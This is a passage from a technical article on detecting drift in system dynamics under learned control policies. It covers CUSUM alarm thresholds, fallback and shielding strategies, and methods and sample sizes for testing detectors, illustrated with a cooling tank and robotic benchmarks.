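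Urbina and colleagues found a similar difference in a room-sized water treatment plant. One of its tanks overflowed when the true water level was 0.3 metres above the reported one. A test without memory prevented this only at thresholds that caused very frequent false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That interval is a rough estimate, because they measured for only 8 hours, long enough for about three false alarms. Most of the earlier detectors in their survey had no memory.

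A good detector may slow a deviation without stopping it. In another part of the plant, water with a pH below 5 would damage filters and pipes. With the most accurate of three prediction models, the pH could fall to 5 without an alarm in a little over 5 minutes, compared with less than 3 minutes for the other two.

Whether there is a ceiling depends on the plant. Suppose that unflagged disturbances add at most d to the deviation at every step, and that a fraction F of the previous deviation remains. If F is below 1, the deviation never exceeds

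d / (1 − F)

Murguia and Ruths prove a bound of this form on the error that false sensor readings cause in a state estimate when the detector tests each reading separately. The proof requires a stable plant. In an unstable plant, where deviations grow by themselves, the error can increase without limit and without raising an alarm.

The cooling tank lies on the border, with F equal to 1, so its deviation keeps growing at a steady rate. The tank could reach its limit after 30 minutes without an alarm, according to the bound for CUSUM with a threshold of 5, again ignoring noise. With the threshold on single residuals, it could reach the limit undetected after 7 minutes.

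The curve is a pessimistic estimate of what drift will do, because fouling isn't tuned to stay just below the alarm threshold. But engineers can use it without having to foresee the drift. If the plant can absorb the largest unflagged deviation, it can also absorb any slow ramp or small loss that stays below the threshold.

The bound applies only until the alarm. The detector does not limit the warming during the fallback's 8 minutes, so engineers still need a separate limit on how large the drift can be. The bound also covers only harm that shows up in the monitored signal. If damaged insulation lets extra heat into the tank, the exchanger may remove as much heat as the model predicts while the tank warms. A seized emergency valve does not affect the curve until the fallback commands it to open.

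## What to do when the alarm sounds

Engineers need to know what an alarm will trigger before they can choose a good threshold for it. Shutting down a plant by mistake can ruin a batch, but starting a spare coolant pump by mistake only wastes a little electricity. If the response does little harm and is easy to undo, engineers can accept more false alarms and set a lower threshold to get an earlier alarm.

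Suppose that the cooling tank fouls once a year, that a missed deadline costs 1,000 units, and that the detector is the 12-minute moving average. The cost of one unnecessary response then determines which of the four false alarm rates compared earlier is cheapest over a year:

| Cost of an unnecessary response | Cheapest false alarm rate | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | one a month | 63% |
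| 1 | one every 36 hours | 29% |
| 0.1 | one every 16 hours | 19% |
| 0.01 | one every 6 hours | 10% |

The less disruptive response rarely protects the tank as well as the more disruptive one, though the table assumes it does. A plant can use both. Suppose the fallback spends the first 4 of its 8 minutes starting a pump. The plant could start the pump when the CUSUM reaches 3 and trigger the rest of the fallback when it reaches 8.8. The pump would start unnecessarily about every two hours, and it would start an average of 6.4 minutes after a real fouling.

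With the pump already running, the rest of the fallback takes 4 minutes, so the deadline for the full alarm moves from minute 12 to minute 16. At one false full alarm a month, the extra time lowers the smallest possible share of missed deadlines from 49% to 26%.

### How likely is it that the dynamics have changed?

CUSUM measures the evidence for a change but ignores how rare changes are. A belief takes both into account. Let p be the probability, given all readings so far, that the dynamics have already changed, and let ρ be the chance of a change at each step. Before the next reading, the belief rises slightly, because the change may have just happened:

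p̄ = p + ρ(1 − p)

Bayes' rule then updates it with the likelihood ratio L of the new reading:

new p = p̄L / (p̄L + 1 − p̄)

In the invented run with a threshold of 4, CUSUM raised its alarm at minute 12. If the tank fouls once a year on average, the belief that it has fouled by that minute is only 0.06%. This matches the ratio of about 1,550 false alarms to every real one at that threshold.

Whether 0.06% is enough to act on depends on the response. Suppose that this is the last chance to act, that an unnecessary response costs C and that a missed deadline costs V. Waiting costs pV on average and responding costs (1 − p)C, so the operator should respond if

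p / (1 − p) > C / V

With V = 1,000 and C = 1, the belief is below the 0.1% threshold, so the operator should wait. With C = 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.01% and the belief exceeds it, so the operator should respond. If there is still time for another reading, waiting can be better than responding even when the belief exceeds the threshold.

### Switching controllers when the kernel changes once

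Controlling such a system is a partially observed Markov decision process, because the state is visible but the mode, either "before the change" or "after the change", is hidden. The optimal policy chooses each action based on the current state and the probability that the change has happened, so it can become gradually more careful as that probability rises. It also accounts for how much an action would reveal about the mode. Computing this policy is usually too slow, even for fairly small systems.

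Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, study a simpler policy. It starts with the controller that is best for the old kernel and switches once, permanently, to the controller that is best for the new one. They compare its cost with that of a controller that is told when the change happens. If the system settles quickly after each switch, the extra cost is approximately

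a · E[steps switched too early] + b · E[steps switched too late]

Here a is the extra cost per step of using the new controller on the old dynamics, and b is the extra cost per step of using the old controller on the new dynamics. If the chance of a change is ρ at every step, minimising this is the same as minimising

E[delay] + λ · P(false alarm), with λ = a / (bρ)

The costs of the two controllers therefore determine how heavily a false alarm counts in the detector. Dahlin and colleagues prove that the best rule for this approximate cost is to switch when the belief reaches a threshold that depends on the current state. A single threshold would be optimal if the readings were independent, but in a Markov process the next transition can be more informative in some states than in others, so waiting is more worthwhile in those states.

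In simulations with five states and three actions, the switching policy cost at most 0.7% more than the controller that knew the change point. In a stock-keeping problem where the demand pattern changed, it cost at most about 3.4% more. That problem was favourable because switching too early cost only 5% to 19% as much per step as switching too late.

Because the switch is permanent, a false alarm leaves the wrong controller running until the change happens, which takes 1/ρ steps on average. For the tank, the fallback would run for a year. If the operator can undo the switch after an hour, a false alarm leaves the wrong controller running for only 1/8,760 as long. The best CUSUM threshold then falls by roughly log 8,760, or 9, so the alarm comes about 18 minutes earlier.

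Banerjee, Liu and How (2016) point out in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* that using the best controller for each transition kernel can slow detection, because the actions with the highest reward are not always the ones that reveal a change soonest. Running a detector alongside the optimal policy can therefore lose a lot of reward. They propose a two-threshold strategy and report that it does better.

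In the tank, the heat that a fouled exchanger fails to remove grows with the valve opening, so opening the valve from 50% to 75% would raise the shift in the residual from σ to 1.5σ and the divergence per reading from 0.5 to 1.125. Crossing a low threshold could trigger this wider opening, which wastes some coolant but more than doubles the rate at which evidence builds up. Crossing a high threshold could then trigger the fallback.

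These policies all minimise an expected cost, and none enforces a hard constraint. Dahlin and colleagues' objective penalises the average delay, which can be short even when many alarms miss their deadline. Engineers could add a large penalty for violations, but the best policy would still accept some if avoiding them raised the other costs enough. The theory also requires that both kernels be known in advance and that the system settle quickly, whereas a fouled tank keeps warming until it reaches its limit. For a hard constraint, it is safer to set the acceptable share of missed deadlines first, then minimise expected cost among the designs that meet it.

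### Stopping, or handing over to a backup controller

Stopping requires the least knowledge of the new dynamics, as long as the system is safe once stopped. A car is safe when parked at the roadside but not when stopped in a motorway lane, and a tank whose contents produce their own heat keeps warming after a shutdown. Where stopping is dangerous or expensive, a backup controller can keep the system running.

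Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, decide at every step which controller should act. They assume that engineers already have a simple backup controller and a region that the system never leaves under it. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, learns the dynamics. Before the learned policy acts, the model predicts what would happen if the policy took one action and the backup then took over for N steps. For each step, it gives a mean μ and a covariance Σ, which define an ellipsoid of likely states x:

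(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ z²

A larger z gives a larger ellipsoid and a smaller chance that the true state lies outside it. If every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the backup's region, the learned policy may act. Otherwise the backup acts. The risks add up, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ per step allows at most a 1% risk over 1,000 steps if the model is accurate enough.

This condition is the weak point under drift. The proof assumes that the dynamics are fixed and that the model's errors stay within a known multiple of its stated uncertainty. After a drift, a model trained on the old dynamics still reports low uncertainty in familiar states. Its ellipsoids are small and surround the path the system would have taken before the change, so the check can pass when the backup can no longer recover. The backup's own region may also no longer be correct.

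In experiments on ten simulated tasks, the shielded policy had no violations at the end of training. But it did violate constraints early in training, when the model was poorly calibrated, and drift can make the model poorly calibrated again. A drift alarm should therefore override the check and keep the backup in control. The backup's region has to be valid for the largest drift engineers intend to cover.

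A reliable backup can also be too cautious to be useful. In one task, a simulated robot had to hop forward on one leg. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot never fell, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this kind of limitation to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region engineers can verify for it.

### Tightening margins as evidence grows

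A response doesn't have to be all or nothing. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, blocks only those actions whose estimated safety cost exceeds a limit τ, and adjusts this limit at every step:

τ = (remaining budget / remaining steps) · g

The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. With g = 1, a budget of 10 units over 1,000 steps starts with a limit of 0.01 per step. If the system has used only 2 units by step 500, the limit rises to 8/500, or 0.016. The limit falls only if g shrinks or a step uses more than its limit. The total can't exceed the budget as long as every step stays within its limit, because each limit is at most an equal share of what remains.

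In four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The benefit was much less clear when cars had to merge into the most strongly altered traffic, where the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198 and the standard deviation of the unshielded rate was 0.083. The shielded rate in this task was 0.0005 in unchanged traffic, so the shield became less effective as conditions changed.

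The guarantee assumes that an action within the limit always exists and that the cost estimate is accurate. Worn brakes can violate both assumptions, because following another car at a given distance becomes more dangerous while the estimated cost stays the same. Traffic density wouldn't reveal the worn brakes either. Engineers could make g depend on the CUSUM statistic or on the belief as well, so that the limit becomes stricter before the evidence is strong enough for a full alarm.

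For robots, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, leave the learned policy unchanged and add a small correction to its actions. The correction has a fixed maximum size, and its strength depends on how far performance has dropped:

strength = minimum + k · (J* − J) / (J* − J_min)

where J* is normal performance, J is recent performance, J_min is the lowest performance since the drop began and k is a constant. As the robot recovers, the correction fades without anyone having to declare the alarm over.

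When a simulated four-legged robot became 15% heavier, the correction cut the time to regain half of the lost reward from 1,950 steps to 168. When the robot's motors weakened to 76% of their strength, it still needed 3,962 steps. Jayasinghe and colleagues measure recovery time rather than constraint violations, and assume that the original policy keeps the robot stable after the change. The correction also responds to performance, so it would start late if the policy kept performance steady despite the drift until its control reserve ran out.

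### Learning a new policy

If the change is permanent, the old policy may never work well again. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre and colleagues, 2021) uses change-point statistics, calculated while the system runs, to decide whether the system needs a new, specialised policy. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) combines a learning algorithm with a detector that has near-optimal guarantees for false alarms and detection delay.

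The guarantees for such methods usually concern regret, which is reward lost compared with the best possible policy. When the dynamics change over time, the comparison is with the best policy for each episode, and the total is called dynamic regret:

regret = Σₜ (V*ₜ − Vₜ)

Here V*ₜ is the expected reward of the best policy for episode t, and Vₜ is that of the policy the agent used.

DARLING (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) can be added to any standard learning algorithm. From time to time it runs a probing episode, in which the agent chooses all its actions at random. The detector uses only the data from these episodes and tests every combination of state, action and step for a change in rewards or transitions. After an alarm, DARLING restarts the learning algorithm and deletes the detector's data. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that, for systems with a finite number of states,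 DARLING's regret grows at the lowest possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that changes are far enough apart and that random actions reach every state with at least some minimum probability.

In ten simulated benchmarks, DARLING collected more reward than the competing methods, even though most of the tests violated the assumptions behind its guarantee. But such guarantees can have little practical use. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER, an earlier method with a similar guarantee, would need at least 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could raise an alarm. They also found an error in MASTER's proof.

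An agent can have low regret and still be unsafe. If a crash loses all the reward of an episode, an agent that crashes in 1% of episodes and is otherwise perfect has less regret than a cautious agent that never crashes but always earns 5% less. DARLING's random actions could themselves cause a violation.

Its detector is also far too slow to meet an alarm deadline. With four actions, if one episode in 100 is a probing episode and each state comes up at a given step in 5% of those, each combination of state, action and step gets a new sample only about once every 8,000 episodes. Relearning should therefore happen after a fallback has made the system safe, preferably in a simulator that engineers have adjusted to the new dynamics.

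### When a robot's partner changes its behaviour

*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested detection and response together. Two simulated robot arms shared a 60 by 40 centimetre workspace. One arm moved objects while its partner followed one of four scripts: it helped, competed for the object, blocked the way or hardly moved. At a random time between steps 30 and 100 of a 200-step episode, the partner switched to a different script. Because the partner is part of the first arm's surroundings, the switch is a sudden change in the dynamics that arm faces.

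The experiment covered 1,200 episodes, and a collision meant that the hands of the two arms came within 10 centimetres of each other. After the switch, there were 2.34 collisions per episode without a detector and between 0.99 and 1.29 with each of the eight detection methods.

Faster detection made no visible difference to the number of collisions. The methods took an average of about 10 to 12 steps, roughly half a second, to detect the switch. A controller that received the true switch time reacted after one step and still had 1.07 collisions. The share of switches detected within three steps ranged from 30% to 86%, but the methods with the lowest shares had about as few collisions as the others. Either the alarm deadline was longer than these delays in most episodes, or the response limited how much an earlier alarm could help.

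In a second test with 300-step episodes, the benefit disappeared. Without a detector, the arm had 2.4 collisions after the switch, compared with 2.6 when it was given the true switch time and between 2.6 and 3.5 with detectors that received no extra information. One method detected 97% of the switches, but its arm spent 13.4 steps within 15 centimetres of its partner, compared with 5.0 steps without a detector. Naik and colleagues attribute differences between the methods to how smoothly the arm adapts after an alarm. This explanation does not account for why an arm that never adapted did about as well as the one with perfect detection.

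The reduction in the first test is weak evidence that detection prevents violations in general, because every episode contained exactly one switch between known scripts, and a human partner would be less predictable. Naik and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate, so the results do not show how often the arm switched away from a good strategy when nothing had changed.

### Recognising a false alarm

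After an alarm, the operator can reset the detector to zero and keep it running while the fallback is in control. If the fallback still uses the tank's heat exchanger and the exchanger is fouled, a CUSUM detector with a threshold of 8.8 has about a 90% chance of raising another alarm within half an hour. If the exchanger is clean, the chance of another alarm in that time is about 0.07%.

At this threshold, there are about 12 false alarms for each real one. If a second alarm sounds within half an hour, the probability that the exchanger is fouled is about 99%. If not, the probability falls to about 0.8%, and after another quiet half hour it is below 0.1%. The second test must use only new readings. The readings that triggered the first alarm were unusually high by selection, so reusing them would make a false alarm look more like a real one.

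The fallback can also hide the drift. If it cools the tank through a separate emergency valve and shuts off the exchanger, the residual returns to zero whether or not the exchanger is fouled. Similarly, a car that has braked to a stop collects no data on its tyres' grip. Any drift is now dormant, so the zero residual is no evidence that the alarm was false. The operator has to test the suspect part directly, for example by sending some coolant through the exchanger while the emergency valve keeps the tank safe.

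The dynamics model may be inaccurate under the fallback too, because it learned mostly from the policy's actions. Engineers should therefore run the fallback on the healthy tank before operation begins and record the residuals for comparison.

### When the learned policy may resume

After a false alarm, the policy can resume once the system regains its normal safety margin. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield returns control as soon as its check passes, which is reasonable while its model is accurate. After a drift alarm, the shield could return control based on an outdated prediction, take it back when the system approaches danger, and repeat the cycle. Requiring a minimum time on the fallback and a much stricter condition for resuming than for raising the alarm prevents this rapid switching.

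If the drift was real and a crew has cleaned the exchanger, the old policy and reference model are valid again once a test confirms the repair. If nobody can repair the exchanger, engineers have to verify the old policy under the new dynamics or train and verify another one. They also have to recalculate the alarm deadline, because a fouled exchanger leaves the fallback with less cooling power.

The detector then needs a new reference, because residuals from the old model would stay shifted and keep triggering alarms. If the new model's average is wrong by only 0.1σ in the direction of fouling, false alarms at a threshold of 8.8 rise from one a month to about one every six days. To be reasonably sure the error is smaller than that, engineers need about 400 readings at a single valve setting, which take almost seven hours. DARLING also has a delay after every restart, because its detector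 has to collect new data before it can detect another change.

The detector is unreliable during these hours, so the fallback should stay in control. Engineers also have to check that the change has stopped. If the heat loss is still growing by 0.005σ per minute, the average residual moves by 2σ while they collect the 400 readings, and the new reference is already out of date when they finish.

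## Testing a detector before relying on it

A test of a detector should produce two numbers: the share of harmful drifts for which the alarm misses its deadline, and the rate of false alarms in clean operation. Engineers can get both in five steps:

1. Choose drifts by their effect on the constraint, before anyone has seen how the detector scores them.
2. Inject each drift while the policy is in control.
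3. Set the alarm threshold on clean runs that played no part in fitting the detector.
4. Count false alarms over a long stretch of further clean operation.
5. Record how many alarms come before the point of no return.

Published benchmarks cover the first three steps fairly well, but few include the fifth.

### Choosing drifts by their effect

Engineers who choose drifts after seeing the detector's scores can easily pick the ones it handles best. For the cooling tank, testing only losses near 1.25σ, where timely detection is easiest, would not show how often the detector misses losses of 0.25σ or 2σ.

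In the ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues chose the fault sizes before running any detector. They applied each fault at many sizes to a pilot policy and measured how far it changed the recorded states or actions. They then selected five sizes per fault, at roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect it could produce. They excluded a combination of fault and environment if, for example, the effect shrank as the fault's nominal size grew, or if the fault made the simulator unstable. Of 54 combinations, 39 passed, and only four of the nine faults passed in all six environments. Scaled dynamics and gradual drift failed in all three simulated walking and running robots, so the study has no results for either fault on those robots.

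This procedure prevents favouritism, but it measures how much the data change rather than how much harm follows. Nasvytis and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by choosing noise levels that cut the reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%. But a policy can keep most of its reward while it violates a constraint. The relevant effects for a safety test are whether the drift leads to a violation, how soon, and whether the fallback could prevent it. A tank test should therefore cover losses from the smallest that reaches the limit up to 2.5σ, where the deadline is zero. Larger losses test only the safety margin.

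The size of the drift can matter as much as the choice of detector. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues multiplied the simulated lander's movements by a constant factor. PEDM, the detector that samples predictions from an ensemble of models, had an AUROC of 0.93 when the factor was 2.2 and 0.61 when it was 1.15. In the ACTI study, PEDM's AUROC for the same fault on the same lander was 0.79, averaged over five drift sizes and ten policies.

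### Injecting drift while the policy runs

Adding a change in dynamics by editing recordings of clean runs produces data that could never occur. In an edited recording, the lander drifts off course while the policy keeps issuing the commands it gave on course. Mittag and colleagues therefore applied their four actuator and dynamics faults during the run, so that the policy reacted to them. They edited recordings only for the five faults in the observations, which is still a simplification because in operation a policy would also react to a faulty sensor.

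The log should contain only what a real monitor would receive. For example, when an engine sticks, the log should include the command sent to the engine but not the action the engine carried out.

Starting faults at random times is better for a safety test than using a fixed time, because the alarm deadline depends on the system's state when the change happens. Nasvytis and colleagues used random times, whereas every fault in OOD-RL-Bench starts at step 166 of a 500-step run. Engineers should also start some faults at deliberately bad moments, such as when a tank is already warm.

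Two checks guard against mistakes in the set-up. A fault of size zero should reproduce the clean run exactly, as it did for Mittag and colleagues. The test must also include runs where the fallback operates under the drift, because a dormant drift cannot be detected until the fallback takes over.

### Comparing scores at the same timestep

Evaluations often compare a detector's scores after the change with its scores before the change in the same run. If scores also rise in runs without a change, for instance because the lander is harder to predict near the ground, the detector appears to detect the change even though its score would have risen anyway.

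OOD-RL-Bench uses a matched-time comparison. It pairs each faulty run with a clean run that has the same random seed, and compares their scores at each step after the change. It calculates AUROC from these two sets of scores, so a rise that occurs in both runs does not count as detection.

The correction most affected a detector that measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories move apart, lowering its average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, close to chance. When Mittag and colleagues gave this detector clean runs and labelled everything after step 166 as faulty, it still reached 0.81. PEDM's AUROC fell much less, from 0.94 to 0.87.

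In the ACTI study, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, appeared to find a change in clean runs. An early pilot with the usual comparison and one policy suggested that giving the model the action raised AUROC by 0.09. When Mittag and colleagues matched the times and used ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010. They made both changes at once, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

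Matched times make the comparison between detectors fairer, but an operator has no clean copy of the current run to compare it with. A detector whose score always rises late in a run could do well in the matched comparison and still raise a false alarm near the end of every clean run. The test must therefore count false alarms separately, at the threshold the detector will use in operation.

### Which faults stayed hard

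OOD-RL-Bench tests eight detectors on nine faults, using one trained policy for the lander and 20 runs per fault. This table gives the result of the detector with the highest AUROC for six of the faults. The third column is the share of clean scores above the threshold that 95% of scores after the change exceed. Each run has 334 steps left after the change, so a run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

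| Fault | AUROC | Clean scores flagged | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 steps |
| Movements scaled by a constant | 0.93 | 17% | 297 steps |
| Stuck engine | 0.92 | 51% | 45 steps |
| Movements scaled gradually | 0.87 | 49% | 326 steps |
| Delayed observations | 0.70 | 85% | 323 steps |
| Movements scaled only when the main engine fires | 0.64 | 88% | 334 steps |

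Sensor noise was almost perfectly detectable, but the changes in dynamics were much harder to detect. Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a real state from a few steps earlier, so it looks ordinary.

The last fault in the table looks harder than it may be. It changes the dynamics only at steps when the main engine fires, but the benchmark labels every step after the change as faulty. Suppose that the engine fires in a quarter of the steps and that the other steps look normal. Even a detector that recognised every altered movement would then have an AUROC of about

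0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.625

An AUROC of 0.64 may therefore be close to the best possible. A CUSUM that added up the clear residuals from the engine firings might still raise an alarm in time, but PEDM, which had the highest AUROC for this fault, never raised one at its own threshold.

### Why a high AUROC can mean constant false alarms

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958 across six environments. This average covers the four faults that passed in every environment, three of which affect only the observations. On the lander, ACTI's AUROC was 0.81 for scaled movements and 0.72 for gradual drift.

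Even on the easier faults, a threshold low enough to flag 95% of readings taken after the change also flagged 12.8% of clean readings. At one reading a minute, that is about three hours of flagged readings a day in a tank with nothing wrong.

If the readings were independent, one in eight would be a new false alarm. But ACTI averages its score over 20 steps, so one unusual transition can keep the score high for a while, and flagged readings come in clusters. Even if every cluster were 20 readings long, a new one would begin about every

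20 / 0.128 ≈ 156 readings

This is about nine false alarms a day for the tank, or one every 1.6 seconds for a robot that acts every 10 milliseconds.

No engineer would choose this operating point, and nobody could set it in advance, because the threshold depends on the scores under drift. It is also stricter than a monitor needs, since it has to catch 95% of all readings after the change, and one reading above the threshold before the deadline is enough for an alarm. A higher threshold might cause far fewer false alarms and still catch most drifts in time, but AUROC doesn't show whether it would.

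### Thresholds and false alarms from clean runs

The threshold used in operation has to be set from clean data alone. For each policy, Mittag and colleagues used 30 clean runs to fit the detectors, 20 to learn the normal score at each timestep, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for the final comparison. A threshold set on the fitting runs would have been too low.

One study set the threshold so that about 5% of clean readings exceeded it. Even if those readings came in clusters of 20, there would be a false alarm about every 400 readings. Nasvytis and colleagues used a target closer to an operator's needs. They recorded the highest CUSUM value in each clean run and set the threshold so that 1% of clean runs would trigger an alarm.

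Estimating a low false-alarm rate takes many runs. If engineers have 50 clean runs and set the threshold at the highest value in any of them, the true rate could still be almost 6% of clean runs, at 95% confidence.

For a system that runs continuously, such as the tank, engineers should count alarms per month of clean operation. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate and none occurs during a time T, the rate is below about 3/T at 95% confidence. The detector therefore has to run for three months without a false alarm to support a claim of at most one a month. If it runs for a year and raises 12, the average is one a month, but at the same confidence level engineers can claim only that false alarms are at least 19 days apart on average.

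The clean period also has to include the conditions the detector will later operate in, such as rare valve settings and warm summer coolant. Engineers can record this period once and replay it for a new detector, since an alarm that triggers nothing does not affect the run. But if they use the recording to choose the threshold, they need a separate recording to measure the false alarm rate.

### What the published delays measure

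With each detector's threshold set so that 5% of clean readings exceeded it, ACTI took an average of 11.1 steps to raise an alarm, PEDM took 12.5 and DEXTER took 46.4. A CUSUM took 182.5, but it accumulated deviations of the states rather than of residuals.

A delay of 11 steps can partly reflect false alarms. Because 5% of readings exceed the threshold by chance, a detector that did not respond to the fault at all would still raise an alarm after 20 steps on average if readings were independent. Clustering of these readings makes the average wait longer. To estimate how many of the quick alarms are due to chance, engineers can run the same detector on the matched clean run and count how often it raises an alarm within the same number of steps.

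In OOD-RL-Bench, average detection delays ranged from 49 steps for a detector based on time-series features to 272 for PEDM, although PEDM had the highest average AUROC. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in its clean validation data, and many scores under drift were unusual but below that threshold. When movements were scaled by a constant, PEDM took 297 steps to detect the change, while the time-series detector took 27 and had nearly the same AUROC, 0.90 against 0.93.

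A short detection delay can be just as misleading on its own. For the fault that depends on the main engine, the fastest detector was a CUSUM with an average delay of 146 steps. Its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, so the fault probably didn't cause its alarms.

Counting a missed fault as the longest possible delay makes the average delay hard to interpret. An average of 297 out of 334 steps could mean that every alarm came about 297 steps late, or that 11% came at once and 89% never came. With a deadline of 50 steps, the detector would miss every fault in the first case and catch 11% in the second. *ReAP* (2026) also averages this way, expressing the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the run's length and counting a missed failure as 1. An alarm halfway through a run may be early enough for one failure and too late for another, so the fraction alone doesn't show whether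 an alarm came in time.

### Counting alarms before the point of no return

An operator cannot determine from any of these delays whether the fallback could still have prevented a violation. The time left for the fallback depends on the lead time, which is the time from the alarm to the violation. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) reports lead time, but OOD-RL-Bench, the ACTI study and the DEXTER study do not.

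One test used a simulated robot arm trained to pick up a box and move it to a target. A critical event occurred if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table. There were no critical events in 100 runs under nominal conditions. The test then introduced five changes separately, with 100 runs each: a larger box, a heavier box, a sphere instead of a box, a box placed near the edge of the table, and a box moving at a constant speed. The box near the edge is an unusual starting state rather than a change in dynamics.

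To find the last step at which stopping the arm could still prevent a critical event, they repeated each run that had one from exactly the same start. They stopped the arm one step before the event, then two steps before, and so on, until the event no longer happened. On average, this deadline came between 10 and 20 steps before the event, depending on the change in dynamics. This method needs a simulator that can reproduce a run exactly.

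The table gives PEDM's results, with the published rates converted to numbers of runs:

| Change | AUROC | Critical events | Preventable by stopping | Alarm in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 51 |
| Heavier box | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 13 |
| Sphere | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 29 |
| Box near the edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 20 |

PEDM had almost the same AUROC with the larger box as with the moving box. It raised a timely alarm before 98% of critical events with the larger box, but before only 29% with the moving box. Most of that difference came from the fallback, because stopping the arm could not have prevented 41 of the 68 events with the moving box. With the heavier box, stopping would have worked every time, but PEDM usually raised the alarm too late or not at all. These two problems need different remedies, so test results should list unpreventable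 violations separately from missed deadlines.

The other two detectors that Haider and colleagues tested also had average AUROCs of about 0.9, but they raised timely alarms for just over half of the critical events, compared with 65% for PEDM.

The change was harmless in 302 of the 500 changed runs, which had no critical event. PEDM still raised an alarm in 81% of such runs, averaged over the five changes. AUROC counts high scores in these runs as correct because the conditions had changed, but for the operator, each alarm stopped an arm that would not have dropped the box. Some of these alarms may still be worthwhile, because nobody knows at the time how the run will end. But they interrupt runs that would have ended safely, so the test should report alarms on harmless drifts separately from alarms on harmful drifts and on clean runs.

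A detector can also raise a high share of its alarms in time by luck. One that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would be in time for every preventable event. Haider and colleagues set their thresholds so that 1% of clean steps exceeded them. A run lasts about 50 steps, so about 40% of clean runs would contain a false alarm if the scores were independent. PEDM was in time for 43% of the events with the heavier box, which may be little better than chance.

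Robotics researchers have begun to measure lead time as well. *RESCUE* (2026) compares the alarm times of several monitors with recoverability horizons, which describe how long a failing run can still be saved. It reports medians for both, and medians can hide alarms that come too late. If half the runs fail fast and allow 10 steps, and half fail slowly and allow 50, a detector that takes 20 steps in the fast failures and 5 in the slow ones has a median delay well below the median horizon but is too late in half the runs. Engineers therefore have to compare each alarm time with the horizon of the same run.

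The final check is to connect the alarm to the fallback and count violations. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes such a test on a robot arm, where an alarm stops the motion and locks the joints. Without this response, 83 of 180 faulty runs left the safe region. Under some strong pushes and large rotations, the arm left the region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor could gather enough evidence. This test also includes computing time and any harm from the fallback, which are left out when a detector only scores recorded runs afterwards.

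### How many drifts a test needs

Suppose that a detector misses its deadline with probability p, and that engineers test it on n independent drifts. The probability that it meets every deadline is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, a test without a single miss would have been very unlikely. The largest p that such a test leaves plausible at 95% confidence therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

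Engineers need about 300 drifts without a miss to claim that the detector misses fewer than 1% of its deadlines. The earlier limit of 0.4% for the tank requires about 750. OOD-RL-Bench has 20 drifts for each fault, so a detector that misses none of them could still have a miss rate of almost 14%.

To pass reliably, a detector needs a true miss rate well below the claimed one. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of detecting all 300 drifts. Engineers can allow one miss instead, but then they need about 470 drifts to support a claimed miss rate of 1%. They have to set the number of drifts and allowed misses before testing, because adding runs whenever a miss spoils the result invalidates the confidence level.

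The drifts also have to be independent. Hundreds of readings after one change count as a single drift because they all come from the same run. Runs that use the same policy and fitted detector are affected by the same errors in both, which is why Mittag and colleagues counted each of their ten policies per environment, rather than each run, as one observation. An engineer who tests one policy and detector can count separate runs, but the result applies only to that pair, so retraining the policy or refitting the model requires a new test.

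A claim about the miss rate applies only to drifts like those in the test. Suppose engineers test ten sizes of fouling with 30 runs each and see no misses. At 95% confidence, the 300 runs together support a miss rate below 1%, but only if the ten sizes are equally common in operation. For any single size, 30 runs support only a rate below about 10%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% for each size, engineers need about 300 runs of each without a miss, or 3,000 in total.

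Tuning the detector on the same drifts used to test it weakens the claim further. If engineers lower the threshold after a miss and repeat the same runs, the new result partly reflects how well they fitted the detector to those runs. They need new drifts for the final test, preferably including types nobody used during development. Mittag and colleagues recommend this for their benchmark because its faults are public and later detectors could be tuned to them.

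A tank that fouls once a year would take 300 years to provide 300 natural drifts, so nearly all of them have to come from a simulator. Engineers can cause a few drifts on the real plant, for example by routing some coolant around the exchanger, and compare the residuals with the simulated ones. If the real residuals are noisier or more strongly correlated, the engineers have to correct the simulator and repeat the test.
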